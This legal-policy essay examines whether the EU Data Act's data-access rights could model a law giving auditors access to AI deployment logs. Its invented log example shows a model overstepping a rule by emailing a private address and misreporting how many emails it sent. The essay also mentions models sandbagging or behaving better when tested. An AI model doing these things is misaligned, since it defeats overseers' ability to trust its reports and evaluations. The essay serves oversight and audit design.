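# The EU Data Act's data-access rights as a precedent for giving auditors access to AI deployment logs

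## Deployment logs, AI auditors and the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) governs who may use the data that connected machines generate. A modern tractor, for example, records data on fuel, location and engine wear that often only the manufacturer can access. The Act gives the farmer a right to that data. The farmer can also have the manufacturer send it to someone else, such as an independent repair shop, and the manufacturer can refuse only on narrow grounds.

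Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and operate the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold data that is comparable in some ways. Whenever somebody uses a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the developer's servers can keep a deployment log, a record of the input, the output and what the model did in between. An outside auditor checking whether a model behaves as its developer claims would find much of the evidence in that log, but developers usually share non-public information with outsiders only under private contracts, on terms they largely control.

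A legislature that wanted to change this could use the Data Act as a model. The Act is a working statute that already settles who holds an access right, which data it covers, what exceptions apply and who enforces it, so another legislature can copy or avoid its answers. It is a precedent only in a loose sense, since lawyers normally use the word for a court ruling that later courts must follow, and the Act does not require anyone to open AI logs to auditors. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, present its provisions as general rules that later EU or national laws could follow in particular sectors. The recitals mostly describe uses such as repair and aftermarket services, so the comparison with AI auditing has to be built from the legal texts, provision by provision.

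### What a log contains

Deployment logs have no standard format. The record below is invented, but its fields are typical. In it, a bookkeeper at a small building firm asks the AI model built into an accounting program to chase customers who have not paid.

| Field | Content of the invented record | Who might object to an outsider reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp and model version | 3 November 2026, 09:14, with the exact version of the model that answered | Hardly anyone |
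| Account identifier | One code for the accounting-software company, another for the bookkeeper | The software company and the bookkeeper |
| System prompt (standing instructions from the company that built the product) | Act as a credit-control assistant; never write to an address outside the customer list | The software company, which may regard its instructions as a trade secret |
| Prompt | Send reminders to everyone more than 60 days late, but leave out one named customer, who is in hospital | The bookkeeper and the customer in hospital |
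| Reasoning trace (text the model writes for itself before answering) | One firm has no address on the list, so the model settles on a private address from an old message | The developer, because rivals could learn from it |
| Tool call (a command the model issues to other software) | Four emails, with recipients and text | The recipients |
| Output | A note to the bookkeeper: three reminders sent, all to listed addresses | The bookkeeper |
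| Safety flag | A low score from an automatic filter that looks for misuse; no human review | The developer, because scores help people learn to evade the filter |

An auditor who read only the output would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The tool call shows a fourth email, and the reasoning trace shows the model deciding to break the software company's instruction. The safety filter missed this because it was looking for a malicious user, and the bookkeeper was not one. To find the failure, somebody has to compare the fields with each other, which is a reason for auditors to ask for whole records and not only for transcripts. (The reasoning trace is useful evidence but not proof of why a model acted, and not every developer keeps it.)

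The same record shows why logs are harder to share than a tractor's data. Fuel readings concern the farmer, the manufacturer and perhaps a hired driver, while the bookkeeper's request involves the developer, the software company, the bookkeeper, several recipients and a sick customer who has never used the product and does not know the record exists. Replacing the account codes with random ones would not protect that customer, because the prompt's free text includes their name and illness.

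One company does not always hold the full record. The developer's copy is usually the most complete. The accounting-software company will often have its own copy of the conversation, but without the developer's safety scores and perhaps without the reasoning. If a business uses the model through a cloud provider, that provider may hold some of the record. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, may have no log of what people do with the model.

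How long a log is kept depends mainly on the developer's own terms, its contracts with business customers and privacy law. In 2025 OpenAI by default deleted traffic through its programming interface after 30 days unless the law required otherwise, and under agreements with some business customers it retained nothing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits retention, since a company may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An auditor who arrives in March to examine the bookkeeper's emails from November could easily find no logs of them. A right of access to logs is therefore of little use without some duty to keep them. The Data Act is not much of a model for such a duty because, according to its recitals, it gives data holders no legal basis for collecting or generating personal data.

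### What auditors could learn from logs

The simplest argument for using logs is that they can capture failures too rare to show up reliably in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day will record it about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by aiming at the places where they expect a model to break, and somebody still has to find those 100 conversations among the 100 million. But failures that nobody thought to test for may appear only in the logs.

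Testers can also imitate criminals' misuse of a system, but only logs show what actual criminals ask for and how often they get it. Public information about misuse is likely to become less helpful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers, notes that developers may respond to misuse by publishing less about their systems' risks and safeguards, to avoid helping future attackers. It adds that developers might run some dangerous systems only internally, or give certain customers versions with fewer guardrails. A tester with an ordinary subscription would not have access to these systems, but their logs, if the developer keeps them, would record what the systems did.

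A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately perform worse to seem less capable. Brundage and colleagues expect such strategic underperformance to become more likely as capabilities grow. Deployment logs record how a model behaves in ordinary work, outside staged tests. They don't remove the problem entirely, since a model could suspect a test anywhere, but an auditor could compare behaviour in evaluations with behaviour in use and ask the developer about any gap.

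Testing is still needed, because a deployment log records only what has already happened to people using the system. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that deployment logs could not have revealed in time and that the developers then fixed.

### Who audits, and how much assurance an audit gives

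Besides the two government institutes, outside evaluators of frontier models include private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of these organisations' staff now work inside developers as embedded evaluators. Most outside assessment still relies on publicly available information and products. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers grant more access, the terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

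Their paper gives "audit" a stricter definition. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks need "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit covers the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It should address intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Under this definition, running a set of test questions on a new model is an assessment but not an audit.

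Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper grades them on four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risk across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, while an audit at a lower level might catch only honest mistakes.

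The scale is useful for logs because "access" could mean very different things. A developer might hand over 500 conversations of its own choosing, let the auditor draw the sample, or let the auditor both draw the sample and check that no records were deleted or left out. Only the third comes close to ruling out deception. If an access law did not specify which kind it required, developers would probably provide the first.

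Brundage and colleagues also want audits to be continuous, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks when a developer changes the model or the software around it, or when users start to behave differently. That favours a continuous feed of log data over a one-off delivery. A continuous feed would also be more intrusive, for users as much as for developers.

Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably do some of the auditing it recommends, so it should be read with some caution. Still, its case against relying on developers' goodwill does not depend on who makes it, because if only some developers accept audits, the careful ones bear the burden of auditing while the public stays exposed to the rest. The paper mostly proposes incentives and institutions, including accreditation for auditors, legal protection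 for good-faith safety research, audit requirements in government purchasing and a body to audit the auditors. Its eight recommended next steps do not include a general statutory right for auditors to obtain a developer's data. The Data Act might offer a design for such a right.

### The Data Act in outline

The Data Act addresses unequal bargaining power over data. Manufacturers often control the data from the machines they sell, have little incentive to share it, and can use one-sided contracts to keep it to themselves, which causes difficulties for smaller firms in particular. According to the Act's recitals, at least two parties generate this data, the manufacturer by designing the product and the user by using it. The user also bears the risks of the product. The legislators therefore concluded that users should have access, and they spread rights of access and use among the parties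 instead of making any one of them the exclusive owner.

Part of that reasoning applies to AI. The bookkeeper helped generate the log by typing the request, just as the farmer generated the engine data by driving. But the auditor didn't help generate the log, and under the Data Act an outside firm gets data because a user asked for it. An auditor who wanted logs from millions of users at once would therefore need either access requests from very many users or a different justification, presumably the public interest in safety.

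The Act has eleven chapters. Chapter II, the core, gives users the right to access data and to have it sent to a third party. Chapter III governs the terms, including price, on which companies must share data with other businesses, and Chapter IV invalidates unfair contract terms that one business imposes on another. Chapter V lets public bodies demand data in cases of exceptional need. Chapter VI helps customers change cloud providers. Chapters VII to IX cover foreign governments' access to non-personal data, technical interoperability and enforcement, and the last two chapters are short and technical.

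The EU adopted the Act on 13 December 2023, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025. The duty to design products so that users can readily access the data covers only products and related services that reach the market after 12 September 2026. Manufacturers therefore had to answer requests for data they could readily obtain before they had to design products for access. An AI log law could follow the same order, requiring access to existing logs first and setting rules on what to record later.

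Each member state enforces the Act by naming one or more competent authorities to hear complaints and investigate, and by setting penalties. *Regulating Data* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that Germany's implementing law took effect only on 30 May 2026, with the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) as the authority. By then, the Act's rights had existed for more than eight months in the EU's largest economy without a complete national system to enforce them. Such a gap would harm an auditor facing a reluctant AI developer more than it would a farmer, because evidence in a log may not last eight months.

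### The pending amendments

The Data Act may change. On 19 November 2025, about two months after it began to apply, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would merge the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data into the Data Act. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the proposal would also exempt small businesses from some cloud-switching rules and amend the GDPR. The most disputed change to the Data Act itself would give companies a new ground, protecting trade secrets, for refusing access to data.

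The member states took almost a year to agree among themselves. Their ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October 2026, but on 21 October they approved a revised one with stronger protection for trade secrets (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

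Accounts of the agreed text differ on whether it changes the GDPR's definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments kept the existing definition. Rijo describes a "relative" definition, under which the same data can be personal for a company that can identify the people concerned but not for one that can't. Rudl says the definition appears unchanged, but new rules on pseudonymisation, the removal of direct identifiers, partly change its effect. If the relative reading prevailed, an auditor who received logs without names and had no realistic way to recover them might fall outside the GDPR for those logs. The bookkeeper's record suggests that free text would seldom meet that condition.

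Negotiations between the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has its own position. In October, Rudl expected the Parliament to have one in February 2027. It may take longer. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026, reports that talks in the Parliament have paused after disputes inside the European People's Party, its largest group. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation lobbying for changes to the package, is the only source for the pause. Either way, the data part of the package will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that Simmons & Simmons say EU heads of government set in March, and for now companies must follow the 2023 rules on data access.

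## The right to send a machine's data to a third party

Chapter II of the Data Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023) contains the right to have a machine's data sent to a third party. Articles 3 to 6 set out the mechanism, and a tractor repair illustrates most of it. Suppose a farmer leases a tractor whose engine starts to lose power under load. The maker's dealer is busy for two weeks. An independent repairer could start tomorrow but first wants to see the engine data, which the tractor sends to the maker's server. The farmer tells the maker to send the data to the repairer.

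### Who may ask and who may receive

Before the farmer signs a contract to buy or lease the tractor, Article 3 requires the seller or lessor to disclose the type, format and estimated volume of data the tractor can generate, whether it can supply them in real time, where it stores them and for how long, and how the farmer can retrieve or erase them. Where relevant and technically feasible, the tractor must let the farmer read the data directly. Where it doesn't, Article 4 lets the farmer request them from the data holder, the company that controls the data, which here is the maker. Article 5 lets the farmer have the maker send the data to a third party, even if the farmer can already read them directly.

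Only a "user" has these rights. Von Hagen's *Internet of Things Data within the Context of the Data Act* treats ownership or a temporary right of use as the deciding factor, so a farmer who leases a tractor qualifies. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), which gives companies non-binding guidance on applying the Act, excludes airline passengers because a ticket gives them no right over the aircraft itself. A machine can have several users. In the Commission's example of a rental car, both the agency and the customer are users. The European Rental Association's *Data Act Guide* (2026) notes that equipment-hire firms constantly face this situation, since many customers use the same machine over time and sometimes more than one uses it at once. Each user can get the data from their own use. A later user may also be able to get data from earlier users' use,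 as far as the earlier users' rights allow, which would help the farmer if the fault began before the lease.

The repairer can submit the request with the farmer's authority. The maker may check that the farmer is a user but may ask only for the information it needs to do so. Volvo CE, which makes construction machines, tells customers that it may ask for details of machine ownership. Apart from this check, according to recital 21, the request should run automatically, without the maker reviewing or approving it.

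Almost anyone in the EU can receive the data, including companies, consumers, research organisations and non-profits. Gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act, are excluded because legislators thought these companies could get plenty of data without help. The maker also has no duty to send data to a recipient without a presence in the EU, even if an EU user wants it to.

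### What the maker must send

The maker owes the repairer all "readily available" data, meaning data that it lawfully obtains from the tractor, or could lawfully obtain, without disproportionate effort. This can include data the maker chooses not to collect. In its *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), the European Commission notes that carmakers leave some data in the vehicle because transmitting it costs money or because they see no business use for it. Such data may still count if it would be simple to obtain. The Commission wrote this guidance for the automotive sector and warns against applying it automatically elsewhere, but its examples fit a tractor engine well.

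On those examples, the repairer would get engine speed, coolant and oil temperatures, fuel flow and fault codes. These are raw data, or data that the maker has processed only enough to make them usable. Simple arithmetic doesn't change their status, so fuel consumption calculated from fuel flow and speed is also in scope. The repairer would not get "inferred or derived" data, which the maker produces through further investment, typically with complex proprietary algorithms. The Commission's examples include driving scores, risk assessments and analyses of crash severity. The law firm Arthur Cox gives another example, an inference from a car's sensor data that the driver is sleepy. The distinction depends on whether the processing creates new information or only refines a record of what the vehicle did. The data used to calculate a driving score normally stay in scope.

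The maker must also supply the metadata needed to interpret the data, because a reading of 104 degrees is of little use without its unit, sensor and time. It must send everything without undue delay, in a common machine-readable format and at the same quality it has itself. In its FAQ, the Commission compares this with what the maker would send to a subsidiary in its own group. If the maker's engineers see a reading every second, the maker can't send the repairer only hourly averages. Where relevant and technically feasible, the supply must be continuous and in real time, so the repairer could watch the temperature while the farmer drives uphill.

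All this is free for the farmer, though the maker may charge the repairer, and it has limited grounds for withholding trade secrets.

The Act does not settle whether the maker has to hand over a copy. Von Hagen considers it unclear whether letting a user view the data on the holder's server would be enough. The Commission's answers allow for on-site access and special tools if they cause no unreasonable complications, such as restrictive locations or time slots.

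### What the repairer may do with the data

John Deere's *Data Services & Subscriptions Statement* warns customers that anyone they share data with may copy, change or redistribute it, and that the company has no control over this. The Data Act limits what a third party may do with data that a maker sends under Article 5. The repairer may use the engine data only for the purposes the farmer has agreed to, and must erase the data when they are no longer needed for those purposes, unless the farmer agrees otherwise for non-personal data. The repairer may pass the data to another firm only under a contract with the farmer. It may not use the data to build a competing tractor, harm the tractor's security, or profile people beyond what the job requires. It also may not use non-personal data to learn about the maker's economic situation, assets or production methods.

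The maker may keep records of the repairer's access only as far as it needs them to carry out the request and to secure and maintain its systems. It may not use the data to learn about the repairer's business in ways that could undermine the repairer's commercial position. The two may be competitors, and a maker that could see which faults a rival was looking up would have an advantage.

The pending Digital Omnibus would leave most of this intact. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* analyses the Council draft, which concentrates on trade secrets, public bodies and cloud switching. The draft keeps several criticised definitions, including a circular one of "data holder".

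### Replacing the tractor with a chatbot

Suppose a legislature copied Articles 3 to 6 of the Data Act but replaced each reference to a connected product with "AI model". (This example leaves aside whether the Act already covers some AI services.) The building firm from the invented log would then be in the farmer's position. A debtor has complained about receiving a payment reminder at a private address, and the firm wants an auditor to find out why the model sent it.

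The building firm would probably count as a user, because it pays to use the model through its accounting software. The accounting-software company would probably count too, just as a rental agency and its customer are both users of one car. But each gets only the data from its own use. The software company gave the model the instruction never to write to an address outside the customer list, so the building firm might have no right to see it. Without that instruction, the auditor couldn't tell that the model had broken a rule. Reconstructing one failure could therefore take requests from both companies, and the software company may not want its product examined.

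Once the requests arrived, much of the mechanism would suit the auditor. Equal quality is probably the most useful rule to copy. A legislature can require the developer to provide whatever its own safety team gets, instead of listing every field an auditor should receive in a law that would soon be out of date. If that team can search full records with tool calls and model versions, a transcript from the user's download page is not enough. The weakness is that an outsider has to know what the safety team gets. An equivalent of Article 3 would help a little, because developers would have to disclose in advance what they record and how long they keep it. An auditor could compare that inventory with the data delivered, though this would not catch a developer that lied in the inventory.

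Metadata matter even more for a chatbot than for a tractor, because a developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An auditor who doesn't know which version answered, and with which settings and tools, can't repeat the conversation to see whether the failure recurs. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be continuous for the same reason, and the Act already provides for data to be supplied continuously. In its FAQ, the Commission recommends interfaces that let recipients retrieve data automatically, and software that sends an update whenever something happens. A company whose whole product runs on its own servers would struggle to argue that continuous supply was technically infeasible.

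For tractors, the limits on tracking the recipient protect a possible competitor. For AI logs, they would help keep the developer from learning what an auditor suspects. A developer that could see which conversations the auditor opened could prepare an answer or fix that one problem before the report came out. Some tracking is still necessary, for example to catch an auditor's employee looking up a neighbour, and the Act permits it for security. The balance is harder to strike if auditors work on the developer's own servers. This is better for users' privacy because no copy leaves those servers, but it lets the developer observe much more. A log-access law should probably settle who keeps the access records and when the developer may read them.

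If auditors could get logs without the holder's approval, developers would lose much of their current influence over when outside assessments happen and what they cover. This kind of access works for tractors because the maker only has to check whether the person has the machine. With logs, someone also has to establish that the auditor is competent and can keep the data safe. If an accreditation body did that once, in advance, individual requests could go through automatically.

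Under the geographical limit, a developer would have no duty to send anything to the UK and US government institutes that test frontier models, because they are outside the EU. The same would be true of any private evaluator without an EU presence.

### Which parts of a log would count

Chapter II covers data on the performance, use and environment of a product, "with the exception of content". Unlike a tractor, which generates hardly any content, a chatbot generates little else, so the exception might exclude most of what an auditor wants to read.

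Recital 16 describes content as textual, audio or audiovisual material, often covered by intellectual property rights. The Commission takes this to mean roughly the result of a creative process, typically for people to appreciate or consume, even if it doesn't qualify for copyright. In its example, the maker of a digital camera must share battery levels, timestamps, location and event logs, but not the photographs. An auditor on the same terms would learn when conversations took place and how long they lasted, but would not see any prompts or outputs. Read literally, the recital is more restrictive than this example, because it also excludes data that a product generates while its user records or displays content, which would include much of the camera's event log.

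On a more generous reading, much of a deployment log resembles the images from a farm machine's camera that assesses plant health. According to the same FAQ, those images should be in scope because they have no creative element and are not meant for human consumption. The bookkeeper's prompt is an instruction to a machine, closer to choosing a gear than to writing a story, and the Commission's vehicle guidance counts a driver's manual commands as raw data. The four emails are harder to classify because people will read them, but payment reminders have no market for the exclusion to protect. A short story written at a user's request would look like content on any reading. Excluding it would leave a gap in the evidence, because people can disguise a dangerous question as a request for fiction.

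The exclusion of derived data may be a bigger obstacle. It would almost certainly cover safety scores, because a proprietary classifier produces them and they add new information about a conversation, as a driving score does about a driver. Everything the model writes also comes from a complex proprietary algorithm. The Commission counts trajectory predictions, risk assessments and the commands of driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping, as derived data. A lane-keeping command is about the closest thing in a car to a tool call. By this analogy, the auditor would lose access to the model's reasoning, tool calls and answer.

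Here too the text supports an opposing reading, because Recital 15 expressly covers data from applications that indicate malfunctions, and the vehicle guidance includes fault codes and the activation status of driver-assistance systems. So a developer might have to disclose that the filter blocked a request, or that the email tool ran four times, even if it could withhold the safety score and the text of the tool call.

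A more ambitious argument applies the Commission's own test, under which engine speed is in scope because it describes what the tractor did. A chatbot produces text and commands, so a record of them describes its operation and adds no analysis. The exclusion protects investment in extracting insights from data, and disclosing an answer the customer has already read does little harm to that investment. The argument is weaker for the reasoning trace, which customers may never see.

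The table applies these readings to the invented record.

| Part of the record | Nearest equivalent in the Commission's examples | What the auditor could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp and model version | Timestamps | All of it, as metadata |
| System prompt | None; another user wrote it | Possibly nothing unless the software company also asks |
| Prompt | A manual command, or text content | Arguable either way |
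| Reasoning trace | A driver-assistance system's risk assessment | Probably nothing |
| Tool call | A lane-keeping command | That the email tool ran four times; the emails themselves are arguable |
| Output | Text content | Arguable, but the bookkeeper has a copy |
| Safety flag | A driving score, or a fault code | Whether the filter stepped in, without the score |

Even under the narrow reading, an auditor could tell that the model's report was wrong by comparing two records. The bookkeeper can hand over the on-screen conversation, in which the model reports three reminders, while the developer's status data show four emails. The comparison would not reveal where the extra email went or why.

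### Unsaved records and models in testing

These rights don't help once the data has been deleted. According to recital 20, the Act imposes no duty to store data on a product's central computer. Recital 24 accepts that a company can't keep data indefinitely for a user's benefit, but expects a reasonable retention policy that lets the access rights work in practice. Von Hagen treats this as an obligation to retain data for a reasonable period, but adds that a company stops being a data holder as soon as it deletes the data. If a developer erased every conversation after an hour, that would be hard to reconcile with recital 24. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and Articles 3 to 6 set no minimum retention period.

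The definition of readily available data provides another argument, because it includes data the holder could easily obtain. The developer's servers generate the reasoning trace whether or not anyone saves it, and saving it could count as a simple operation. For machines that process data on board, the Commission's FAQ suggests temporary buffers, time-limited retention, or sending the user a copy at the moment of processing. It also recommends giving users a reasonable chance to copy data before the holder anonymises it. A log-access law could turn these suggestions into a short compulsory holding period. None of these measures would cover a model that runs entirely on a customer's own device and sends nothing back.

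Data from products in testing are largely out of reach as well. Recital 14 leaves prototypes outside the Act. Article 5(2) removes the third-party right for data from the testing of new products not yet on the market, unless a contract permits a third party to use them. Without this rule, a haulier trying out an unreleased truck could send the truck's data to a rival manufacturer's supplier. The exclusion is more of a problem for AI, because a developer may run a dangerous model internally for a long time, or never release it. Such a model has no outside user to request its data, so even without Article 5(2), someone other than the user would have to hold the right.

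The exclusion would have limits. Under the Data Act, any supply of a product for use in the course of a commercial activity puts it on the market, even without payment. A free "research preview" open to the public would therefore be on the market, whatever the developer called it. It is less clear whether a new version would be on the market if the developer tested it on a small share of live conversations. The Act treats each individual tractor as a separate product, and it is not obvious what the equivalent unit would be for a model that changes every few weeks.

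### An auditor under a repairer's duties

An auditor who received records in this way would take on the repairer's duties, some of which suit audits badly. The worst fit is Article 6(2)(e), which bans using the data to gain insights into the data holder. Farmers have a matching protection, and The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions* mentions that manufacturers may not use machine data to estimate a farm's value. A repairer does not need to know how the maker's factory works, but an auditor may well need to know how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer screens every conversation or only some, because the cause of a failure can lie in the training or the screening. If the auditor inferred from the reasoning traces that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks at the expense of following instructions, that would be an insight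 into a production method.

The ban might be narrower than it looks. It covers non-personal data, so free text about identifiable people may fall outside it. It would then restrict auditors most when someone has anonymised the records. Recital 32 also mentions reverse engineering as a possible lawful purpose, for example to repair a product. That suggests a recipient may study how the product works, though not how the company makes it.

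It would be harder to argue that the ban covers only commercially damaging insights. Articles 4 and 5 refer to harm to users' and recipients' commercial position when they restrict what the holder may learn about them. Article 6(2)(e) has no such qualification, and a court could treat the difference as deliberate. A log-access law would do better to exempt audits outright and protect the developer through confidentiality.

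The other duties cause smaller problems. The recipient may use the data only for the purpose agreed with the user, so an auditor hired by the building firm to explain one email could not use the record in a report on the model's general reliability unless the firm had agreed to that. The auditor would also need a contract with the firm to give the record to a second auditor for checking. Having to erase the record when the job is done could destroy the evidence for a finding that the developer later disputes. A standard consent form could cover all of this, but users would have to agree to something long and broad.

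The Act limits both the use of data and access to it on security grounds. Article 6(2)(f) forbids uses that harm the product's security. Publishing the exact prompt that defeats a safety filter could count as such a use, but reporting it privately to the developer should not. Article 4(2) lets users and data holders agree to restrict access where it could undermine security requirements set by law and seriously endanger people's health, safety or security. A developer might write that restriction into its standard terms and apply it to conversations in which its safeguards failed, the ones an auditor would most want to see. But it would have to identify a legal security requirement and notify the national competent authority if it refused to share the data.

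### When only volunteers' records reach the auditor

Recital 35 lets product data go to a third party only at a user's request. This is no obstacle for the farmer, who wants the repair and also holds the right, and the repairer needs data from only one tractor. But an auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves across all its users, most of whom have no reason to make such a request.

Suppose 100 million conversations include 100 failures, the one-in-a-million rate used earlier. If users who supply 0.1% of the conversations opt in, the auditor receives 100,000 records. If these users are typical, each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among those records, so the expected number of failures in them is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one.

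A random sample of 1% of all conversations would contain one failure on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows some variations.

| What the auditor receives | Failures expected | Chance of seeing any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of conversations, from typical volunteers | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| As above, but people involved in the failure opt in a hundredth as often | 0.001 | 0.1% |
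| As above, but people involved in the failure opt in 100 times as often | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Random 1% of conversations | 1 | 63% |
| Random 3% of conversations | 3 | 95% |

These figures assume that each failure reaches the auditor independently of the others, but real failures may cluster. If all 100 come from one customer's badly configured product, the auditor sees all of them if that customer opts in and none if it doesn't. The expected number is still 0.1, but the chance of seeing any falls to about 0.1%, assuming that this customer is as likely to opt in as any other. A random sample of individual conversations still has a 63% chance of including at least one failure. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises a failure on sight, which is optimistic with 100,000 records and more so with a million.

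The chance of seeing the failure at least once rises to 95% if the supply of records is continuous. This assumes that 100 million conversations is one day's traffic and that the volunteers leave their permission in place, so that the auditor receives 3 million records in 30 days. An opt-in scheme could therefore find a persistent failure, as long as the failure also affects the kind of people who volunteer.

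People who misuse a model are unlikely to ask the developer to send their records to an auditor. If someone has had a model write phishing emails, the record might be evidence of a crime. In the table's second row, such users opt in a hundredth as often as everyone else, which is probably still too often. Other failures go unreported even though nobody is hiding them. Users won't report what they never noticed, and they may not object to a wrong answer that flattered them. The building firm, for example, learned of the fourth email only because a debtor complained.

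Volunteers are most useful for studying harm that people notice and resent, as in the third row. A service that helped dissatisfied users send their records to an auditor could collect such cases quickly, and the auditor might learn more from a few well-documented ones than from a large random sample. But the auditor could not use these cases to estimate how common the failure was, since the users would have come forward because they experienced it.

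The Data Act also offers a way to recruit more volunteers. Recital 33 envisages intermediaries that pool access to many users' data for large-scale analysis, provided that each user stays in full control. Article 5 bars gatekeepers from paying users for their data but does not bar other recipients, so an auditor could offer money. A trusted intermediary with a small budget might increase the 0.1% several times over. Auditors investigating misuse would still lack the records they need, which belong to people who don't want an auditor reading their conversations.

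## AI services already within the Data Act's reach

Parts of the Data Act already apply to AI services. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci (2026), who manages a law firm in Malta, criticises AI companies and their lawyers for assuming otherwise. Gauci argues that whether the Act applies depends on what a service does and how the provider sells it. The same model can therefore fall under one chapter when built into a car, under another when offered through a programming interface, and perhaps under neither in a consumer app.

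### The lamp and the medical question

Article 1(4) extends the rules on connected products to virtual assistants, "insofar as they interact with a connected product or related service". The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that takes requests in speech, writing or gesture and responds by opening other services or controlling devices. The model in the bookkeeper's accounting program would probably qualify, since it opens an email service. But meeting the definition gives nobody a right to any data unless the assistant interacts with a connected product or related service.

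Suppose someone tells a voice assistant to dim a lamp to 30%. The provider's server turns the speech into text, identifies the lamp, sends the command and records that the lamp dimmed. The person then asks whether it is dangerous to have taken two blood-pressure tablets instead of one, and the assistant answers. Under recital 23, the access right covers the first exchange, even if another company made the lamp, but not the second, which is unrelated to the lamp. The lamp's owner could have the provider send an auditor the time, the command and the lamp's response, and probably the spoken instruction too, since it isn't a creative work. The right would not give the auditor the medical answer, even if that answer was wrong.

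Some requests are harder to sort. If a single recording contains "My chest hurts and I can't find my pills, turn the light up", the provider might hand over the command and cut the symptoms. When the owner asks how much electricity the lamp used this week, the right should cover the record if the assistant got the figure from the lamp, but probably not if it estimated the figure from general knowledge.

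Splitting a session like this can also leave the auditor without the explanation for the part they receive. If the assistant advises the user to rest and then switches off the lamp without being asked, the lamp's record shows a command with no request, and the reason for the command is in the medical exchange. The owner could argue that the exchange became related to the lamp once it led to a command, but recital 23 doesn't address such a case.

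It may also be unclear which company to ask for the data. In Gauci's examples, a language model acts as a car's conversational interface, is part of a smart-home hub or operates industrial equipment. Gauci considers the provider in each case either a data holder or a third party. A developer that only supplies the model to a carmaker could be neither. According to recital 22, a company that only processes personal data on another's behalf is not a data holder. The request would then go to the carmaker, whose copy of the data may lack the developer's safety scores.

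For now this covers a small share of what frontier models do, but the share would grow if models controlled more machines. When a model steers a warehouse robot, nearly every tool call it makes is an interaction with a connected product, and the warehouse operator could ask for the record of it.

### Exporting logs under the cloud-switching rules

Chapter VI helps customers switch cloud providers and lets them take their "exportable data" with them. Article 2(38) defines this as the input and output data, including metadata, generated by the customer's use of the service, except anything that is the intellectual property or trade secret of the provider or a third party. Unlike Chapter II, this definition does not exclude content or data derived by complex algorithms.

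Gauci writes that the Act provides no access to model outputs as such, citing recital 15, which excludes information that proprietary algorithms infer. That seems right for connected products. But recital 15 explains Chapter II, and Chapter VI expressly treats output data as exportable. If a model falls within Chapter VI, its answers should be exportable along with the prompts.

Chapter VI applies only to a "data processing service", the Act's term for cloud computing. Such a service lets customers use shared computing resources over a network whenever they need them, with little help from the provider. The resources must also be configurable, scalable and "elastic", which means that capacity grows and shrinks with demand. A paid model API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to a model, seems to fit because a programmer can open an account and send ten requests or ten million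 without contacting the developer.

The European Commission's answers on switching don't mention AI models. They apply the chapter to all online software with the characteristics in the definition, but distinguish a customer who uses such a service as such from someone who only uses a function that runs on it, such as listening to music. Gauci applies this test to AI:

| Service | Within Chapter VI, on Gauci's reading? |
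|---|---|
| Model API that businesses pay for by the token (a fragment of text) | Yes, because the customer is in substance buying computing |
| A large cloud company's platform for hosted models | Yes, and more clearly, because the underlying cloud is already covered |
| Consumer chat app | Probably not, because the user wants answers, as a streaming subscriber wants music |
| Business version of a chat product | Increasingly likely as customers get control over workspaces, retention and custom-trained models |
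| Specialised legal assistant | Probably not, if the customer only buys research or drafts |

A developer could dispute the first row. An API customer usually can't choose the chips or the operating system and gets text back, so the developer might argue that it also sells answers, just in bulk. Recital 80 weakens this objection because it counts software, applications and services among computing resources. Gauci expects the boundary to depend on how broadly the EU's Court of Justice reads "configurable" and "elastic". The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that individuals, as well as organisations, count as customers, so the consumer app's problem is the nature of the service, not that its users are individuals.

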